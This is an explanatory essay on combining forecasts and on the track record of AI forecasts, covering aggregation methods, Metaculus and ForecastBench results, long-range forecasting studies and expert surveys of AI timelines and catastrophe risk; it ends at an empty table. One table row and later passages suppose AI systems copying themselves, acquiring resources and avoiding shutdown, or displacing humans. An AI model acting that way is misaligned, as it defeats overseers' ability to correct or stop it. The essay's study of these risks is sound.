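Suppose two people predict next year's top score on an AI test, and the answer turns out to be 70. If they say 50 and 80, their average is 65, which is closer than either guess. If they say 40 and 50, their average is 45, which is further off than the guess of 50.

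For squared errors there is an exact formula, as Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues explain in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026):

(*p̄* − *y*)² = average of (*pᵢ* − *y*)² − average of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)²

Here *pᵢ* is each person's forecast, *p̄* is the mean forecast and *y* is the outcome. The left side is the crowd's squared error. The first term on the right is the average individual squared error, and the second is diversity, meaning how widely the forecasts spread around their mean. The guesses of 50 and 80 have an average squared error of 250 and a diversity of 225, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The guesses of 40 and 50 have an average squared error of 650 and a diversity of 25, so the crowd's squared error is 625.

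Diversity can't be negative, so the mean forecast's error is never larger than the average error of the individual forecasts. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that this doesn't imply the crowd beats most of its members. Adding wild guesses to increase diversity doesn't help, because they also raise the average individual error.

Adding forecasters helps less when their errors are more correlated. If *N* equally good forecasters have errors that average out to zero over many questions, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, the squared error of their average forecast is ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N* times an individual's. Averaging ten forecasts cuts the squared error to 28 percent of an individual's when the correlation is 0.2, but only to 82 percent when it is 0.8. At a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand forecasters would only cut it to about 80 percent.

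### Ways to combine the same five forecasts

Suppose five people give an event chances of 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. Their mean is 35% and their median, the middle answer, is 20%.

To calculate the geometric mean of odds, each probability is first converted to odds, so a 10% chance becomes 1 to 9, or 0.11. The method then multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root (0.42) and converts that back into a probability, about 30%. Forecasts near 0% or 100% affect this result more than they affect the mean. If one person says 10% and another says 0.1%, the mean is about 5%, and it hardly changes if the second person says 0.01% instead, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 1% to 0.3%.

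An organizer who knows the forecasters' records can also give more weight to those who have been more accurate. Organizers can extremize any combined probability, which means moving it away from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power above 1.

| Method | Combined forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Median | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
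| Geometric mean of odds | 30% | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Mean, with the person who said 10% counted four times | 26% | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with a power of 2.5 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| *Average of the five individual scores* | | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Whether or not the event happens, the mean forecast scores 0.10 better than the five people do on average, because 0.10 is the diversity of their forecasts. But if the event doesn't happen, three of the five people score better than the mean. The median isn't guaranteed to beat the average individual score, and it does worse than that average if the event happens. One event can't show which method is best, because lower forecasts always score better when the event doesn't happen.

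There is a good argument for extremizing, even though it looks like cheating. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value, and two experts who each see one flip come up heads. Each should put the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds. If they saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is also two-thirds. If they saw different flips, there have been two heads, and the right forecast is three-quarters. Averaging gives two-thirds in both cases because it treats separate evidence as if it were shared.

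The right amount of extremizing depends on how much knowledge the forecasters share. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, perhaps because teammates have already told each other what they know.

### Which method has done best?

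*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports the largest experiment, from the Good Judgment Project's political tournament. The project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to a prediction market, where they traded on outcomes, or to polls, where they stated probabilities. Across 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

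*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) examines why the methods differ in accuracy, using four years of data from the same tournament. It splits error into noise (random scatter), bias (a systematic lean) and missing information. Simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise. Markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and used more of the crowd's information.

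On Metaculus, timing has affected accuracy more than the formula for combining forecasts has. The table gives Brier scores for 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on all subjects. A typical question drew 78 forecasters.

| Method | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| The same, extremized with a power of 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 |

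Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every method more than switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds did. Extremizing made almost no difference here, and it did worse than the plain geometric mean on a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Weighting by date can't improve the results of a survey that everyone answers once, in the same month.

Metaculus's forecasts have been less accurate on AI than on other subjects. In 2023 Metaculus scored its 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, which had drawn 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people. The community's median scored 0.207 (lower is better). Metaculus's own combination, which gives more weight to people with better records and then moves the result closer to 0% or 100%, scored 0.182. Across all subjects, the community's score has been between 0.107 and 0.126 (Spiro 2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*).

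Metaculus published the AI scores to answer critics who had called its AI forecasts close to chance. It compared them with the 0.25 that a forecaster would score by always saying 50%, which is an easy baseline to beat. About 70% of the questions in Metaculus's main feed resolve "no", and someone who said 30% to every question in such a set would score 0.21. If the AI questions resembled the rest, the community's 0.207 barely beat that rule. The AI questions may have been harder, as Metaculus suspects, but 64 questions are too few to tell. In Metaculus's simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

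The community did better on 88 AI questions with numerical answers. Metaculus scored these by treating each as a long series of yes-or-no questions ("will the figure be below 10? below 11?") and averaging the Brier scores. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Metaculus's own combination did slightly worse here, at 0.103. The community had been overconfident on the AI questions it predicted worst, and extremizing increased that overconfidence.

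### How the researcher surveys get a single year

Combining forecasts is harder in the AI researcher surveys, because each person gives several points on a timeline. In 2016, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three answers, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Then they averaged everyone's curves. The headline date is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%.

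Averaging researchers' probability curves can give a different year from the median respondent's, even with the same answers. Suppose three researchers put the 50% date 20, 30 and 200 years away, and each thinks the chance per year is constant. The median date is 30 years away. But the third researcher sees only a 10% chance that the event will have happened by then, which lowers the average. The averaged curve doesn't reach 50% until year 41, when the three put the chance at 76%, 61% and 13%.

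The 2016 results show gaps in the same direction. Among respondents who gave dates, the median for HLMI was 40 years, while the headline figure was 45. For full automation of labor, the median was 90 years and the headline figure about 120. Some of that gap also arises because the headline figures include respondents who gave probabilities, and they tended to expect later dates.

Averaging also shifts the early end of the forecast closer to the present. The combined curve gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years, but the median respondent who gave probabilities put the 10% point at 20 years. A minority who expect HLMI very soon can produce that early 10% almost by themselves, and a reader could easily mistake it for a typical researcher's view.

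A gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so the method can't properly represent someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

The combined forecast also depends on who answers the survey. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 30 years away when their answers were combined, while those who had been undergraduates in North America put it 74 years away. Grace and colleagues counted every respondent equally, so a different mix of regions would have changed the overall forecast, perhaps by more than a different formula for combining the answers would.

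### When everyone is wrong in the same direction

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the score that AI reached on the MATH test, and domain experts gave it 21.4%. No weighted average of those two figures could have a better Brier score than the experts' 0.62 (lower is better). Extremizing, which moves a forecast further from 50%, would have made things worse because both groups put the chance below 50%. With a power of 2.5, the experts' 21.4% becomes 4%, and their Brier score rises to 0.93. A pool that relied on the most optimistic individuals could have done better, but only if someone had identified them in advance.

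The AI Digest survey of 2025 contains both kinds of error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that some respondents predicted scores above about 1.82, the estimated maximum, on the RE-Bench research test. Those mistakes had little effect on the median, because a median doesn't depend on how far out the extreme answers are. But most respondents guessed too low on AI company revenue, so the median was too low as well. A bigger sample of similar people would have made that median more stable but not more accurate.

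A statistician can correct a shared bias if it shows up in a long series of past questions whose outcomes are known. Satopää and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate bias from a single question that hasn't resolved yet, and every question about HLMI is of that kind.

### Pooled judgment and trend lines

Extending past trends avoids some of these shared errors because it doesn't depend on whether progress feels plausible. In the 2022 tournament, the participants' median forecasts showed no sign of being more accurate than simply assuming that current trends would continue.

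ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems on real future events and compares them with a group of superforecasters. In October 2025 the institute extended the trend in AI scores and projected that AI would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The expert panel LEAP later forecast when AI would beat that level. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median dates of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public.

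Several AI systems became statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That isn't the same as beating them, so the panel's question may still be unresolved. But the trend line's projection looks closer than any of the median forecasts, and those of the experts and the public look years too late.

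Trend lines can also mislead, especially short ones. Metaculus runs contests between a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the best AI bots. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the humans won. In the four contests from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. Anyone extending that series would have expected the humans to pull further ahead, but in the next contest, in spring 2026, the bots nearly tied with a score of −1.25 (Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*). The general trend in AI models' abilities would have been a better guide than four noisy results.

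### AI systems as forecasters

Good Judgment disputes the claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024 on different questions, using a statistical adjustment to account for the difference. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it isn't neutral, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

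The Metaculus contests don't have this problem, because humans and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. The spring contest had 99 shared questions, and the difference between the teams could easily have been due to chance. The humans still looked stronger individually, with nine of the ten ahead of every bot. Combining forecasts may have helped the bots more. The humans could see and discuss each other's forecasts, so each person's answer probably already included some of the benefit of pooling.

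*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares forecasters with a harder benchmark than the superforecasters, the crowd price. ForecastBench takes about half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and gives forecasters the current crowd price for those questions. By August 2026 it had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price. After allowing for the number of tests, none clearly beat the price, though the best AI system and the superforecasters' median came close. Because the price is a pooled forecast, this is some of the best recent evidence for pooling.

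Pooling forecasts from several AI systems improves accuracy less than you would expect from the number of systems. Spiro gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people. By the formula above, averaging three such models removes only about 15 percent of the squared error. The comparison with people is probably too harsh on the models, because part of the correlation comes from measuring every model against the same yes-or-no outcome. For example, two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors.

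Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, used 113 Metaculus questions to find the best way to divide five forecasts among five newer models. The best combination used four models. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score most, by 1.7 points on a scale where 0 means always saying 50% and 100 means perfect foresight. Grok 4 was only third best alone, but its forecasts differed more from the others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that removing either one lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. These gains are small, and the researchers chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, which inflates its score.

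Including weak forecasters can cancel out the benefit of combining forecasts. In the spring contest, Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots all did better than the top bot alone, but bigger teams did worse as they added less skillful bots. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which asked AI models and people to rank new ventures by future success, found that every combination it tried did worse than the best single model, though nobody knew which model that would be until the results came in.

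One way to combine forecasts is to learn from past questions how much weight to give each forecaster. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models about 254 questions from the forecasting site Manifold, without letting them search the web. A simple statistical model, trained on 160 older questions to weight the 15 answers, beat every single model and every standard average on 94 newer ones. Douven kept the newer questions separate because some models had probably seen the answers to the older ones in training. The large commercial models led the small ones by 36 percent on the full set, but by only 9 percent on questions that resolved after all the models' training had ended. This is a reason to be suspicious of tests of AI forecasters on past events.

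People can also use AI while making their own forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant improved people's accuracy even when the researchers had told it to be overconfident. But forecasters who all consult the same few models may start to share those models' mistakes. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, and found no clear shift toward the models' answers. However, the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured, and its post-release forecasts are from early 2023, when far fewer forecasters were using AI.

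## Does accuracy on short-range questions carry over to long-range ones?

Accuracy on short-range questions sometimes carries over to long-range ones, but the evidence is thin and none of it is about AI. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence. It found that specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than other educated people did, even over 25 years. Specialists in border conflicts had no such advantage over any period.

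Nobody has yet scored AI forecasts over periods much longer than ten years. People most want to judge forecasts that give dates several decades away or probabilities of catastrophe by 2100, so they look for forecasters who were right about last year and ask them about the end of the century.

### What that step assumes

Accuracy on short-range questions can carry over to long-range ones only if it comes from skill rather than luck. Skill is hard to show when many outcomes have the same cause, as the four AI results in the 2022 tournament did.

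For accuracy to carry over, the skill behind short-range forecasts also has to help with long-range ones. Someone can predict next year's benchmark score by extending a trend, with no idea how governments will treat AI in 2060. And whatever drove events while the forecasts were accurate has to keep driving them.

A forecaster who is right about the near future can still miscalculate the chance of an event over a longer period. If an event has a chance *f* of happening each year, independently of other years, its chance of happening within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war therefore becomes 63.4% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common shortcuts that give the wrong answer: adding the yearly chances, which gives 100%, and averaging them, which gives 1%. So two people who agree about next year can disagree completely about 2100 because they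 calculate differently.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock questioned 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the first group and 11 of the second were specialists in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group were specialists in secession and border conflicts. The others were highly educated generalists. For each of about 20 countries, the forecasters estimated the chance that it would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible secessions and border changes. They spent roughly a minute on each country.

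Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly. A forecaster might be able to say which countries are likely to build a nuclear bomb within 25 years, but nobody could name the US president that far ahead. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject and range | Share that happened | Always saying "no change" | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
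| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists and generalists were less accurate at longer range, but beyond five years both groups still beat a forecast of "no change" on both subjects. The nuclear specialists also beat a harder baseline, which used hindsight to give every country the true average rate. Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to exaggerate the danger because that would make their field look important. On average they did overestimate it slightly, but by less than the generalists. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

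Specialists did better because they more accurately distinguished the countries that would get nuclear weapons from those that wouldn't. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report that specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea an average chance of 71 to 75% of getting them within 25 years, while generalists gave 51 to 54%. All three countries went on to test weapons. Specialists also gave lower probabilities than generalists for Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, which didn't. The specialists' largest error was giving Iran a 52% chance.

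The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests why expertise helped in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. Building a bomb requires a few things, such as the technical means and a government that thinks the weapon is worth the sanctions. Borders change for many reasons that differ from place to place, so knowing a lot about Sudan doesn't help much with Ukraine. On this view, expertise is most useful where events follow rules that outsiders don't already know.

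The study is a weaker test of whether accuracy lasts than its 25-year span suggests. Each longer forecast range included the shorter ones, so Pakistan's tests in 1998 count as a success at all three ranges for anyone who foresaw them in 1997. Five of the 25-year nuclear forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 came true. Only one of those events, North Korea's first test in 2006, came more than ten years after the forecast, and only the 13 people questioned in 1988 made forecasts about it that far ahead. The specialists also earned credit for countries that stayed non-nuclear, but many of those forecasts were easy. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and say they gave forecasters easy questions in a calm period of history.

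The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. Specialists put it at 5% within ten years, and generalists at 13%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. A single war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with specialists scoring 0.85 and generalists 0.73 (lower is better).

The two groups gave almost the same answer for the next century as a whole, 40% and 42%, so their forecasts for 2097 are too close for the 25-year record to help anyone choose between them.

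### Other records of long-range forecasts

Forecasting platforms provide little evidence on this, because most of their questions are short-range. In six years of Good Judgment data cited by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the average question was open for 214 days. Comparing a platform's long-range and short-range questions can also mislead, since they are usually about different things. A five-year question about whether a stable government will survive may be easier than a one-month question about a close vote. The long-range questions that have already resolved also include too many that an early event settled. Tetlock avoided both problems by asking about the same countries at each range and waiting for all the deadlines to pass.

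Old forecasts from outside tournaments could in principle fill the gap. Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, lists some that are precise enough to check. In one from 1980, the world's population was projected to reach 6.35 billion in 2000, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980. Muehlhauser also points out that even a precise forecast can become uncheckable, because a statistic that an agency measures reliably today may no longer exist in reliable form when the forecast falls due.

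### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, so the lower forecast always gets the better score, whatever the real risk was. If one person gives extinction by 2100 a 20% chance and another gives it 0.1%, and humanity survives, the first forecast has a squared error of 0.04 and the second has one of 0.000001.

Waiting a few years hardly helps us tell which long-range risk forecast is right. If the risk is 1% a year, there is a 90% chance that the event won't happen in the next decade, and if it is 0.1% a year, the chance is 99%. A decade without the event is nearly as likely at either rate, yet over a century the risks are 63% and 10%.

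For catastrophes that leave survivors, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is −ln(*f*) when an event given probability *f* happens. If a disaster happens, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score, 0.98 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, so forecasters have more reason to take a small risk seriously, though this doesn't solve the problem for extinction.

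Ezra Karger, who helped run the 2022 tournament, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't yet know how to measure such small probabilities, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* goes further, arguing that the tournament's long-range forecasts read more like opinion polls. That seems fair for the figures on extinction, since they record what careful people believe and no past results show how far to trust them.

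### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring is meant to give forecasters an incentive to think carefully about long-range questions. An organizer recruits a group of skilled forecasters and pays other people for accurately predicting the group's forecasts. If those people expect the group to weigh the evidence carefully, their best strategy is to do the same. The organizer can pay them within weeks, without waiting for the outcome.

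The 2022 tournament used a version of this method, with bonuses for people who predicted other participants' forecasts well and wrote persuasive explanations. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have understood the evidence better, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose views were already close to the typical view had an advantage.

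The method's weakness is that it rewards agreement with the group even when the group is wrong. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025. If someone had good reasons to say 40%, but the organizer paid for predicting the superforecasters' answer, saying 40% would have cost that person money and 2.3% would have scored perfectly. AI won gold, so on an ordinary Brier score, where lower is better, 40% gets 0.36 and 2.3% gets 0.95. Rewarding persuasion as well gives a dissenter some reason to speak up, but it works only if the others listen, and Karger and colleagues found that forecasters in that tournament mostly didn't change their minds.

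Reciprocal scoring can therefore make people think harder about an extinction forecast, but it can't show whether the forecast is right.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find near-term events that would narrow the disagreement between two camps over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, fewer than a million people survived or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

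This was an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. They debated online and held one-on-one video calls in which each had to summarize the other's position. By the end, both sides could do this well.

The two groups still didn't agree. The skeptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to notice AI after GPT-4 came out, rather than because of anything the skeptics had said. Karger sees no evidence that a thousand hours would have produced agreement.

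The participants and organizers suggested about 250 near-term questions and made forecasts on 37 of them, nearly all with a 2030 deadline. For each, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organizers calculated the chance of catastrophe given a "no" from those figures. Each number in the table is a separate median, so a row doesn't always add up.

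| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried / skeptics | Worried group's risk if yes / no | Skeptics' risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected AI safety researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
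| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Progress in technologies that could kill everyone | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Some of the most informative events were other people changing their minds, which is little help in working out what would persuade those people. The question in the first row, about a finding by METR (an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar body, did more than most to bring the camps together. For a typical pair of opponents, knowing the answer would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Faster economic growth in the near term had no informational value for the median member of either group.

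The expected changes are small partly because of arithmetic. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also see more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1%, because that possibility alone would put the risk above 0.1%. So the skeptics had to expect little change in their estimates, however open they were to evidence. They would raise their estimate tenfold if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they didn't expect evaluators to find this.

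Most of the questions run until 2030, but the answer to the one about mathematics is in substance yes, whatever its detailed rules require. AI solved a great many new problems in 2026, including famous ones. Both groups had thought this unlikely, and the worried group, which might have been expected to foresee faster progress, gave it half the chance the skeptics did. By both groups' own account, this result should hardly change their estimates of the risk. Another question was about AI's forecasting skill. AI systems roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench in July 2026, and if that counts as a yes, the skeptics' stated risk rises from 0.1% to 0.2% and the worried group's from 21% to 26%.

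### Should the misses on AI change views about 2100?

The case for a large change starts with the superforecasters' poor record. In 2022 their median date for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the domain experts' was 2030, but it came in 2025. Some skeptics in the 2023 project had argued that human-level AI was much harder than experts thought, or that 2100 was too early for AI that could wipe people out. Anyone who relied on those arguments should now be more worried. The skeptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which has repeatedly proved wrong for AI's abilities.

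However, the two sides mostly agreed about what AI would be able to do. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI made similar forecasts on 45 shorter-range indicators, so we can't use those results to tell which side is right about extinction. Participants' accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of risk. In the 2023 project, the skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work.

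If a catastrophe requires AI of that kind, the skeptics' figures imply about a 0.13% chance of catastrophe once such AI exists, and the worried group's imply about 23%. If the skeptics were certain that such AI would exist, instead of 90% confident, their overall estimate would barely change. The two groups disagree almost entirely about what happens afterward: whether AI systems develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society responds.

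That argument is right about most of the gap, but the skeptics' timeline still looks too long. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. That implies a wait of more than three centuries after AI overtakes people at most mental work. Superforecasters expected Olympiad gold to take 13 years and it took three, which is a good reason to doubt such a long wait. If the wait is much shorter, more of the danger falls before 2100. Even the skeptics saw a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, compared with 40% for the worried group.

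So the misses are a reason for skeptics to raise their estimates of an AI catastrophe this century, perhaps several times over. But going from 0.12% to 20% is a more than 160-fold increase, and faster progress on benchmarks can't justify it without some evidence that the AI is also dangerous and hard to stop. Expecting slow change has been much more accurate for jobs and climate technology than for AI's abilities, and a catastrophe would depend on institutions as well as machines.

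The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust a group about 2100 if that group is right about 2030. The most useful results would be about how people respond to danger, but even those may be hard to interpret. One question was about two AI disasters with large and rising death tolls. In quick ten-minute forecasts, the worried group's median risk estimate was 37% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't. In a more carefully specified version, it was 17% if they happened and again 23% if they didn't. The change in wording may explain part of the difference, but disasters could reasonably raise the estimate by showing that AI is dangerous, or lower it because they might frighten governments into acting.

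## What do current expert surveys say, and what corrections does the record support?

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. The 2026 forecasts of the expert panel LEAP imply about 2057 for a less demanding kind of AI. Most median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe lie between 2 and 10 percent, though the questions differ a lot. The record supports moving forecasts of AI test scores and mathematics earlier, and doubting company leaders' dates for machines that have to work in the physical world. For jobs, it mainly supports widening the range of forecasts, and for catastrophe it supports no correction beyond that.

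### What AI researchers said in 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues repeated their 2016 survey in summer 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. In 2023 they invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the new venues gave similar answers to the rest. The questions hardly changed, so comparing the years is reasonably fair.

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance moved by only one year. In the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier. The date for full automation of labor moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. Forecasts for narrow tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. Compared with 2016,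 later respondents gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks, even though the date for HLMI had moved earlier.

Respondents also rated the argument that AI that does nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But on a separate question, the median estimate was a 20% chance of a dramatic speedup within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within 30 years.

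Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon", so the 2023 survey seems to be the latest with a full write-up. It predates nearly all of AI's successes in mathematics.

### What the expert panel said in 2026

LEAP has surveyed its members regularly since June 2025, mostly about what will happen by specific dates, so that its organizers can later check the forecasts. Its experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with about 12 minutes for the 2016 researcher survey, and wrote explanations of their forecasts. The economists on the panel were no more skeptical than the others. Only 8 percent of comparisons between pairs of professions showed a significant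 difference, and chance alone would produce about 5 percent.

In its survey wave of April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

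In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected less of AI than experts did, but the two groups' views have since moved closer. The same wave repeated a 2025 question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

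Other groups, like the AI Digest respondents, expect AGI much sooner. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years.

### Turning the panel's answer into a date

The panel's 2050 date for AGI applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert sees a 20% chance that it won't. The date is therefore not the year by which the experts think AGI is more likely than not. The overall chance of AGI by a given year is the conditional chance for that year multiplied by the 80% chance that the panel does agree before 2100.

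| By the end of | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which gives a date of about 2057.

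This date is approximate because the calculation assumes that the chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, and because it multiplies two medians, which may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives at all, at 80%, 30% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 48%, 24% and 47.5%, with a median of 47.5%. The shortcut is exact only if ranking the experts by how sure they are of AGI gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. The two rankings probably do nearly match, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

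The panel's AGI should be easier to build than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work and can cost more than a human worker. Yet the panel's date is about ten years later than the 2023 survey's. Part of the difference may come from the questions. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the panelists were predicting when other panelists would agree that AGI had arrived, which could be some time after it did. The 2023 survey also averaged everyone's curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes this averaging as one of several judgment calls behind the survey's headline dates.

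### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

| Who | Year | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
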